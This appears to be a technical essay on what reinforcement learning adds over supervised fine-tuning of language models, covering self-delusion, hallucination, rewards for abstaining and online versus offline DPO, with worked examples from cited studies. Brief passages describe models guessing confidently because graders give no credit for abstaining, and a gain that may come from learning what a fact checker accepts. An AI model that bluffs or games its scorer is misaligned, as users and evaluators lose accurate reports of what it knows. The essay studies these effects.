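Results vary widely between runs, but the differences are all in the same direction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version in which the learner repeats its last action, and addresses it without further interaction. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such offline remedies can have strong guarantees.

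De Haan and colleagues propose finding the right inputs by experiment. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then test which subset works, either by asking the teacher about situations where different subsets lead to different actions or by letting the network act with each subset it tries and recording the total reward. On the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the right inputs. Asking the teacher took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games, asking the teacher didn't work because agreeing with the teacher was a poor guide to scoring points, but trials with the real score worked.

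### Several answers to one prompt are an experiment

The same idea explains why a model can learn something from RL on its sampled answers that it can't learn by copying. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations answer questions about obscure dates. In 800 of them, the writer knows the date, states it firmly and is right. In the other 200, the writer is unsure, hedges and is right half the time. Firm answers are always right here because the writer's knowledge causes both the tone and the right date. A model that copies the data will write firmly about 80% of the time, even about dates it doesn't know.

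Suppose the model writes 100 answers to one question about a date it doesn't know. Eighty are firm and 20 are hedged, and 10% of each group are right, which is 8 firm answers and 2 hedged ones. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.1. Subtracting the mean gives each right answer a weight of +0.9 and each wrong one −0.1. The weights add up to 8 × 0.9 − 72 × 0.1 = 0 for the firm answers and 2 × 0.9 − 18 × 0.1 = 0 for the hedged ones. Training doesn't push the model towards either tone, because the tone made no difference to the score.

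This works for the same reason as a drug trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so that healthier patients can't choose it more often. Here the sampler's random draw decides the tone, and the question and the model's knowledge are the same for all 100 answers. Given the text so far, each token is drawn at random, so any average difference in score must come from the token and its effect on the text that follows.

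The experiment's result doesn't depend on the policy gradient. If we ran SFT on only the model's ten right answers, eight of them would be firm, so the firm share would stay at 80%. Filtering the demonstrations in the same way would keep 800 firm answers and 100 hedged ones, raising the firm share to 89%. Both methods use supervised training on right answers, but only the second raises the firm share, because only the demonstrators knew the dates.

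(The model in this example still writes firmly about things it doesn't know. To change that, the score would have to punish a firm wrong answer more than a hedged one.)

A set of preference pairs isn't always an experiment. If a person wrote every preferred answer and the model wrote every rejected one, the person's knowledge is again a confounder. Even if one model wrote both answers, the reward model has to infer which of their many differences mattered to the rater. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes research on three robot tasks in which reward models trained on comparisons learned the wrong features, even with many comparisons. Once a reward model has learned to reward a firm tone, trials will correctly show that the tone raises the score, and the policy will learn to use it.

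### Expecting a worse player to take over

Douglas and colleagues describe another fault, in which the hidden cause is the player's identity. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they do next, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model trains on games by players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them make a losing move later. To get good play, we ask the model for the moves of a player who won. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so the model starts with one a third of the time. Yet when it does, it plays two more diamonds and wins every time. The model chooses its first move as if a random player would make the later moves, even though it will make them itself. This mismatch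 is called predictor-policy incoherence.

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it won, train on those, and repeat. For the card game, exact calculation gives these results:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model asked for a winner's moves | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
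| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

With each round, the model bases its predictions more on its own later play. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this kind, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action. They also show that retraining on the model's own actions removes self-delusion. This retraining doesn't require a teacher who knows the hidden cause, because the outcome of each attempt supplies the missing information.

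Their experiments with small transformers support this only in part. In one, the model had to set 15 switches to match a secret code, and the last five settings changed every game. The teacher had the code and always succeeded, so the model learned to predict success whatever it did. Retraining on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, cut the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. But the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had learned to predict that it might fail, which is useful, but it still didn't have the code.

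In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. But the measure of incoherence didn't fall consistently. When the model moved first, the measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts a fall only in the limit, but the better scores may have had a cause other than reduced incoherence.

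### Do current language models do this?

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations contain enough information about the hidden cause. A model with a long document in its prompt, for example, has little left to infer from its own guesses. By this reasoning, the effect should be strongest when the prompt is short, the facts are obscure and the model can't look anything up.

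Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found something similar in a bookkeeping task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. In every turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then tested whether it correctly updated the previous total in turn 100, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse when errors were added.

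The model can see everything it needs here, so this differs somewhat from the two-box problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model writes the most likely continuation, which after many errors is another error. The writer's carefulness could also be a hidden confounder like the one in the card game, with the model treating the errors as evidence of a careless writer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A more direct test of self-delusion would train two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, showing only one of them what the demonstrators knew, and compare how strongly each relies on its own guesses.

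Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which RL had trained to reason before answering, kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But the history also omitted their earlier reasoning, and they worked out each turn without referring to previous answers. Removing the history helped the ordinary models too, so RL may not explain the result. Problems also occur outside such artificial tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites research by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation didn't recover.

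A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell which words are its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models can do this to some extent. They gave five chat models answers written by each of the five and measured how spread out each model's next-token predictions were as it read. Every model's predictions were least spread out on its own text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, and the effect was almost absent in chat models of about 2 billion parameters.

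The effect doesn't require training on the model's own outputs. In OLMo 3 32B, it appeared after SFT, though only for text in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to text elsewhere, and RL with verifiable rewards made it larger. A model that recognises its own text may still treat it as evidence. The models became more certain after their own words, which could mean that they were following a plan, but a model that believed its own guesses would also become more certain. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and fairly old models, and didn't test agents, whose transcripts mix their own words with documents and program output.

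## What do demonstrations fail to teach about wrong answers and unknown facts?

A demonstration shows one good answer to one question, but not which other answers would be as good, which would be wrong, or what to say when the model doesn't know the answer. Goldberg based an argument for RL on each of these gaps, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

The weakest argument is about phrasing. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are equally good answers, but SFT pushes the model towards whichever the demonstrator wrote, even if the model was already likely to write the other. A scorer would accept both. Goldberg was never convinced that this matters much. Over many demonstrations, the model learns the different ways people phrase things, because the SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the whole distribution of responses.

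### Learning that an answer is wrong

Goldberg is more convinced by the argument that demonstrations contain only positive examples. Suppose a learner has to work out a teacher's rule for a set of numbers. The rule is "even numbers", but the teacher shows only 4, 8, 12 and 20. A cautious learner concludes that the rule is "multiples of 4", and won't be corrected if the teacher keeps showing multiples of 4. A learner that can ask "is 6 in the set?" finds the mistake with one question, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. In RL, sampling an answer is like asking such a question, and the score is like the teacher's reply.

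The guarantee doesn't limit the number of questions. A learner searching for one code among a million needs about half a million guesses on average, while a demonstration gives it the code at once. Teachers also rarely withhold examples on purpose. If a teacher drew ten even numbers up to 100 at random, the chance that all ten would be multiples of 4 is about one in a thousand, so the absence of other even numbers would be evidence that they don't belong. SFT can use this evidence because a model's probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of answers that appear lowers the probability of those that don't. The argument is strongest for plausible mistakes that the demonstrations are too few to rule out.

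Facts are a good example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can learn from true statements alone and still produce false ones. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors. They test the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements, then

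$$\text{error rate of the model} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate of the classifier} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model with no other information gives each of the 364 wrong dates and the one right date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Here $\delta$ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

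If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies only to a model that stays calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but it's a poor model of the text. They also cite a 2018 algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues that reduces such errors by asking a judge whether statements are valid. The algorithm needs a reasonable amount of data but too much computation to be practical.

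### Training on wrong answers alone

Feedback that an answer is wrong can help a model even if it doesn't include the right answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RL on maths problems often works about as well when it only penalizes wrong answers as when it also rewards right ones.

For example, suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.1. One gradient step against the most likely answer, with a step size of 1 on the scores that produce these probabilities, changes them to about 0.438, 0.441 and 0.120. The right answer gains most of the lost probability because it was already the most likely alternative. If the model is guessing an unknown birthday, the same step spreads the lost probability over 364 other dates and teaches the model almost nothing. So negative feedback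 can improve reasoning when the model already gives a good answer substantial probability, but it is a very slow way to teach a fact.

The choice of wrong answer also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses were much more useful for training than random wrong answers. SFT on demonstrations alone lacks negative examples, but RL isn't the only way to supply them. The same paper describes supervised ways to use mistakes, such as having a teacher correct them or marking them as wrong in the training text. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers without new sampling.

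### Teaching a model to invent

Goldberg's main argument comes from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. As The Decoder reports, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a store of facts and fine-tuning to learning how to use that store. If the model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it on a question about the film's genre teaches it to give answers that it knows. But SFT on a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, when the model has never come across it, teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know.

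When a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know, Goldberg argues, the model may memorise that one answer, which he considers harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise and learn to make up something that looks like an answer. The person writing the demonstration can't tell which facts the model knows, so Goldberg concludes that RL is necessary. In RL, invented answers are usually wrong and get low scores, so the model should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. The argument applies to questions the model answers from memory, not to tasks like summarising a document in the prompt or writing a story.

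The problem also arises when the demonstrations come from another model. If ChatGPT's answers include facts that a small model hasn't learned, training the small model to copy those answers teaches it to make facts up. Goldberg adds that it may also learn to say "I don't know" about facts that it has learned and ChatGPT hasn't.

Leo Gao made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. It resembles the self-delusion in the example of the two boxes, but it also covers cases where the model has all the information and is worse than the person at using it. For instance, a model that copies a person with a calculator will use the calculator as often as the person did, even if its own mental arithmetic is much worse. Gao's main worry is that the model gives no sign that it has guessed.

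### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions.

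The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on held-out questions was highest, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and accuracy on new questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

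$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, as fractions of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points. In practice, accuracy with such a dataset fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training data, though by less.

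So memorising can do harm, contrary to what Goldberg had assumed. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Research by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), suggests one reason: after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer in unrelated contexts.

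But this only partly supports the invention argument. The models answered every question, so the experiment couldn't show whether SFT made them invent answers where they would otherwise have abstained. It showed that they could no longer recall some facts they had recalled before, which may be ordinary forgetting. Stopping training early prevented most of this loss. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one base model, because sorting the facts took more than 15 million runs of it.

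Training on facts that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts that it consistently got right.

### What a model falls back on

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave models the option to abstain. They expected a model with no useful information about a question to make a "blind guess", the response that does best on average over the unfamiliar questions in its training data.

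For example, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions where the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, equally often. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the training answers were spread evenly over A to D, the model's guesses were too.

They then used trivia questions and varied how the model learned to respond to unfamiliar ones. In the RL runs, a right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3.

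| Training | Treatment of unfamiliar questions | Behaviour on new unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The true answer | Mostly wrong answers |
| SFT | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| SFT | As many "I don't know" labels, but spread over all questions at random | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |
| RL | Abstaining scores −3 | Guesses |
| RL | Abstaining scores 0 | Mostly "I don't know" |

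The first row matches what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. But the choice between SFT and RL didn't determine whether the model invented answers. RL also produced guessing when abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, and SFT taught the model to abstain when the labels matched its knowledge.

### When does answering pay?

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - c(1-p)$ from answering. This is more than 0 when

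$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$ the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and with $c = 9$ only if it is more than 90% sure. With $c = 0$ the threshold is 0, so any guess is at least as good as abstaining. Turned round, a threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. (Kalai and colleagues give the same formula but print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where it should be 3.)

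Kang and colleagues' scores fit the same rule. A correct answer scores +2, a wrong answer −3 and an abstention 0, so $c$ is 3/2, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being correct is above 60%. When abstaining also scores −3, answering is better if $2p - 3(1-p) > -3$, which holds for any $p$ above zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most graders set $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, guessing an unknown birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one with the same knowledge that admits when it doesn't know. With $c = 3$, the same guess would lose almost 3 points on average. They propose adding the penalty to existing benchmarks and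 stating it in each question, so that the model can adjust to it.

A benchmark doesn't train a model, so this explanation also requires developers to choose training methods that raise benchmark scores. That seems likely, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it. *TruthRL* (2025) provides more direct evidence from training. When right answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers and abstentions both received the same lower reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. An abstention can't score above the mean of the attempts at a question under this reward, so no update makes abstaining more likely.

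Gao's claim that RL gives a model a reason to be calibrated therefore holds only if the score penalizes overconfidence. Human raters may not penalize it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Schulman raised a related problem with OpenAI's reward model, which learned from rankings. A ranking can place "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer, but how confident a model should be before it answers depends on how far apart the three are in value, which a ranking doesn't specify.

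Models still rarely signal that they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged in only 24.7% of wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of right ones, and answers without a hedge were wrong 40.2% of the time. When a question left out information needed to answer it, such as which person or place it was about, the models pointed this out or stated what they were assuming in only 5.7% of their answers.

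### Rewarding "I don't know"

One remedy is to score right answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. In *TruthRL*, models trained with this reward still abstained at a meaningful rate. But *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which the same reward can make a model default to abstaining before it has learned to answer.

Suppose the model tries a question eight times, gives six wrong answers and abstains twice. The mean score is −0.75, so each abstention gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. An abstention gets a positive weight whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This agrees with the 50% threshold for $c = 1$, and abstaining on such questions is the right policy if the model's knowledge is fixed. Early in training, though, a model may give mostly wrong answers to questions it could later learn to answer. If it starts to abstain every time, all eight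 scores are the same and it learns nothing more from the question.

Developers can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when $p > (a+c)/(1+c)$. With no penalty for wrong answers and a reward of 0.25 for abstaining, the model should answer when its chance of being correct is above 25%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

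RL also can't reward an answer that the model never gives. Goldberg suggested SFT on some examples of "I don't know", followed by RL, but warned that either method might make the model abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* found that supervised training before RL can help a model abstain when it should, but only if developers apply it carefully. Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach the model how to express doubt and RL to teach it when to do so.

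### RL or information about the model?

SFT can also teach a model when to express doubt, if the developers first check what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which the model knew half the facts and replaced the answers for the other half with "I don't know". The shares of right and wrong answers below are calculated from their figures for how many questions the model answered and how often it was right.

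| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. The relabelled model would score lower than the original on a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers, but it scores higher once the penalty $c$ is above about 0.2. Relabelling also stopped the decline from long training, since 61.8% of the answers the model gave were correct both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

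The relabelled model still answers too readily for some purposes. With $c = 3$, it would score worse than a model that refused every question, because less than 75% of its answers are right. This is unsurprising, since Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know" only for facts the model had got wrong 170 times out of 170. A developer who wanted a 75% threshold could use "I don't know" for every fact the model got right less than 75% of the time.

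Goldberg's claim that RL is necessary is therefore too strong, but he was right that a demonstrator who knows nothing about the model can't teach it when to abstain. When Kang and colleagues assigned labels at random, the model was trained on just as many examples of "I don't know", but they were unrelated to what it knew, so it didn't learn when to use the phrase. Teaching a model when to abstain requires checking that particular model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues did this before training, and RL does it throughout training.

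Checking throughout training helps because a model's knowledge can change along the way, making earlier labels less accurate. Long answers are also hard to relabel. For example, someone would have to rewrite each biography to include only what this model knows. With RL, the model can write the biography and a scorer can judge the facts in it.

Kang and colleagues tried this with biographies and plots of books and films. Each true fact scored +2 and each false one −3. Checking facts was too slow to do during RL, so they trained reward models to predict the score. They trained one on answers by GPT-3.5 and the other, which they call conservative, on answers by Llama 2 7B, the model they were tuning. Llama tends to make mistakes about unfamiliar subjects, so the conservative reward model learned to predict low scores for answers about them.

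| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

Compared with the standard reward model, the conservative one led to far fewer false facts and about as many true ones. Going from SFT to RL with the standard reward model added 6 and 9 points, and switching to the conservative one added another 11 and 26. Both RL runs used the same prompts and algorithm, so most of the improvement came from training the reward model on Llama's own mistakes. The same automatic fact checker labelled the reward models' training data and measured the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what that checker accepts.

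## What can reinforcement learning add if the reward model was fitted to the same data?

The fact checker in Kang and colleagues' experiment provided information that the demonstrations lacked. Much of RLHF has no such source. The reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use directly, and no rater sees the new answers it scores. Even so, training on newly written answers (online) usually produces a better model than training directly on the pairs (offline). In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask where the improvement can come from.

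The puzzle rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $T$ be what the raters want, $D$ the pairs they judged and $R$ the reward model. Since $R$ learns about $T$ only through $D$,

$$I(T; R) \le I(T; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reward model can lose information about the raters, but it can't gain any. New samples from the policy don't help, because they depend on the policy and not on the raters.

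### When the two methods give the same model

Any policy can serve as a reward model if we score an answer by its log-probability, $r_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose that the reward models we consider are exactly the scores that some policy in our set would give. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose scores fit the raters' choices best. Training a reward model then gives $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The RL step maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a bonus for spreading probability that stands in for the usual KL penalty:

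$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)] + H(\pi) = -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

This is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so RL returns the policy that direct training would have found.

For example, suppose raters prefer answer A to B 75% of the time and B to C two-thirds of the time. Direct training makes A three times as likely as B and B twice as likely as C, which gives probabilities of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. A reward model gives A a reward $\ln 3$ higher than B's, and B a reward $\ln 2$ higher than C's. RL then makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives the same 6 : 2 : 1 ratio.

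Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with the usual starting model and KL penalty, showing that RLHF and DPO give the same solutions as long as the policy set contains the best ones. Neither theorem depends on the number of preference pairs or which answers they cover, but both assume perfect optimisation.

They also look at SPIN, a self-play method from 2024 that has demonstrations but no raters. SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. If the loss is linear in the difference between the two scores, its gradient is

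$$g_{\text{SPIN}} = g_{\text{SFT}} + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The last term is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the policy gradient. On average, this variant makes the same updates as SFT, and the model's own answers add only noise. The result doesn't cover other loss functions, which can give some pairs more weight than others.

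### A gap that the theorems don't predict

To test the theory, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts. They first trained each model with SFT, then ran offline DPO on about 93,000 pairs that people had ranked. To make the reward model, they added one layer to the same SFT model to turn its output into a score, then trained it on the same pairs.

For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The loss and settings were the same as for offline DPO. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 posts. The win rates in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* come from three training runs:

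| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes when both methods started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. In the smaller model, online training also added 9.6 points to a policy that DPO had already fitted to the preference pairs, whereas a second pass over the pairs added only 2.5. Online training also did better on the objective that both methods are meant to optimise, so GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to explain the advantage.

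The online method here is only a small step towards RL, because the policy generated all its answers in one batch before training and the update used DPO rather than a policy gradient. The experiment therefore tests whether feedback on the model's own answers helps, but provides little evidence about any particular RL algorithm.

### Five explanations that may not be enough

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap and reject five as incomplete. One of the five comes from Tang and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that feedback on the policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels come from a reward model that learned only from the old pairs. With enough computation, one could find the best policy for that reward model without sampling. Samples are therefore unnecessary in principle, but they could still make a difference in a training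 run of limited length.

**Coverage.** Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods need pairs covering a wider range of answers than online methods do. The KL penalty is an average over the answers that the policy writes, and offline DPO can't control it for answers that are missing from the data. Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the only pair says that A is better than B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, so these two policies have the same loss:

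| | A | B | C | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One policy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Another policy | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The last policy nearly always writes C, which nobody has judged. Anyone who sampled from it would notice.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap, but they cite work in which adding a KL penalty, estimated from samples, didn't fully close the gap between DPO and online methods. SimPO, an offline method with no such penalty, also performs well. They add that their own online and offline runs used the same penalty. That point is weaker because, as the coverage argument implies, the same loss should control a policy better when the pairs consist of the policy's own answers.

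**Easier optimisation.** Xu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that offline training is more likely to get stuck at a poor solution. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment that used the same loss and number of steps. A more careful version of the argument is that redundant data can save computation. Extra digits make a Sudoku easier, for example, even if the original ones already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts for online training. Win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%, although the original batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

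Swamy and colleagues conclude that more varied data isn't the main reason online training beats offline DPO. Developers often train reward models on a wider mix of answers than they use for DPO. To remove this difference, Swamy and colleagues made new pairs from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. The 1.4B model then scored 56.8% with offline DPO, and a further round of online training raised its score to 65.2%.

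In the same test, however, online DPO starting from SFT scored 58.8%, only 2 points above offline DPO trained on the model's own answers. The gap was 6.4 points when offline DPO used the original pairs, which came from various models. So around two-thirds of that gap may have come from training on the model's own answers, which doesn't require a reward model. The comparison is rough because the labels also changed from people's to GPT-4o's.

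**Better generalisation.** Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 that online methods do better when the answers with the highest reward lie outside the preference data. This would require reward models to generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues found that, for 1.4B models, the likelihood on held-out preferences was 0.593 for an ordinary reward model, 0.567 for scores implied by a policy's log-probabilities and 0.526 for those implied by DPO, where 0.5 means no information. These figures partly reflect how the scores are scaled, but the order was the same when each model picked the best of many summaries, where scaling doesn't matter.

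Reward models therefore seem to generalise better. But the models in this test had the same starting point and the same pairs, so the difference still needs an explanation.

### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the amount by which judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while filling in the grid may take a long search. If people's preferences follow fairly simple rules, a reward model could learn those rules from few examples, and RL could then train the language model to write answers that satisfy them.

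A maze shows how this could reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a maze has 100 squares, and the learner knows where the walls are but not which square is the exit. A teacher always takes the shortest route to the exit, with a fixed rule for ties. If the learner treats the right direction in each square as a separate fact, it has $4^{100}$ policies to choose from. If it instead assumes that the teacher is heading for some exit, it has only 100 exits to choose from, and it can plan the route once it has picked one.

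For deterministic teachers, the earlier bound on how often the learner departs from the teacher was $p = \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With 1,000 routes and $\delta = 0.01$, $p$ is 14.3% for the learner that memorises directions and 0.9% for the one that looks for an exit.

Both learners get the same information from the routes, but the better one also assumes that the teacher has a simple goal and computes a policy from that goal. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out either step. It limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data, but real learners extract less.

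Swamy and colleagues make the same argument about RLHF. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple reward models and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the policies that are each optimal for at least one of them. They prove that training a simple reward model and then running RL gives the same result as fitting the preferences directly while considering only policies in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. The theorem assumes the policy network can represent all of these policies. Offline DPO searches the full set of policies $\Pi$, because nobody knows a convenient way to restrict the search to $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$.

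This argument is difficult to apply to language models because a reward model is usually the same kind of network as the policy, and often the same size, so it has just as many possible settings. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. They cite several proposed reasons for this, but their argument doesn't depend on which is right.

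They also explain why a policy is more complicated than the reward it maximises. With an entropy bonus, the best policy chooses token $a$ after text $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}.$$

The policy has to account for every way the text could continue. With 50,000 possible tokens and summaries of 53 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible summaries at the start. A reward model only has to score the summary it is given. DPO fits the reward through the policy's token probabilities, so it has to learn the policy, which is the harder function, even though a short formula relates it to the reward.

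Swamy and colleagues offer evidence that judging summaries is simple. They had a 6.9B policy write several summaries and used reward models of different sizes to pick the best. A 1.4B reward model did about as well as a 6.9B one, but making the policy larger improved the results. This fits their explanation, although the larger reward model may have needed more data to benefit from its size.

### Tests that should close the gap

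If this explanation is right, online training should have little advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways with the 1.4B model.

The first test used two-word summaries, which require little planning ahead because they have so few tokens. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and another round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. The same step had added 9.6 percentage points in the longer task.

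They then replaced the raters with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. The model could not see the reference. Judging perfectly would require knowing every reference summary, and a model that knew them could easily write the best answer. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

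Both predictions came true, but both results would also be expected under other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers more of them, and we would also expect a smaller gap under the coverage argument. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no way to learn the hidden references for new posts. It therefore couldn't learn the reward and shouldn't have helped, regardless of why good reward models do.

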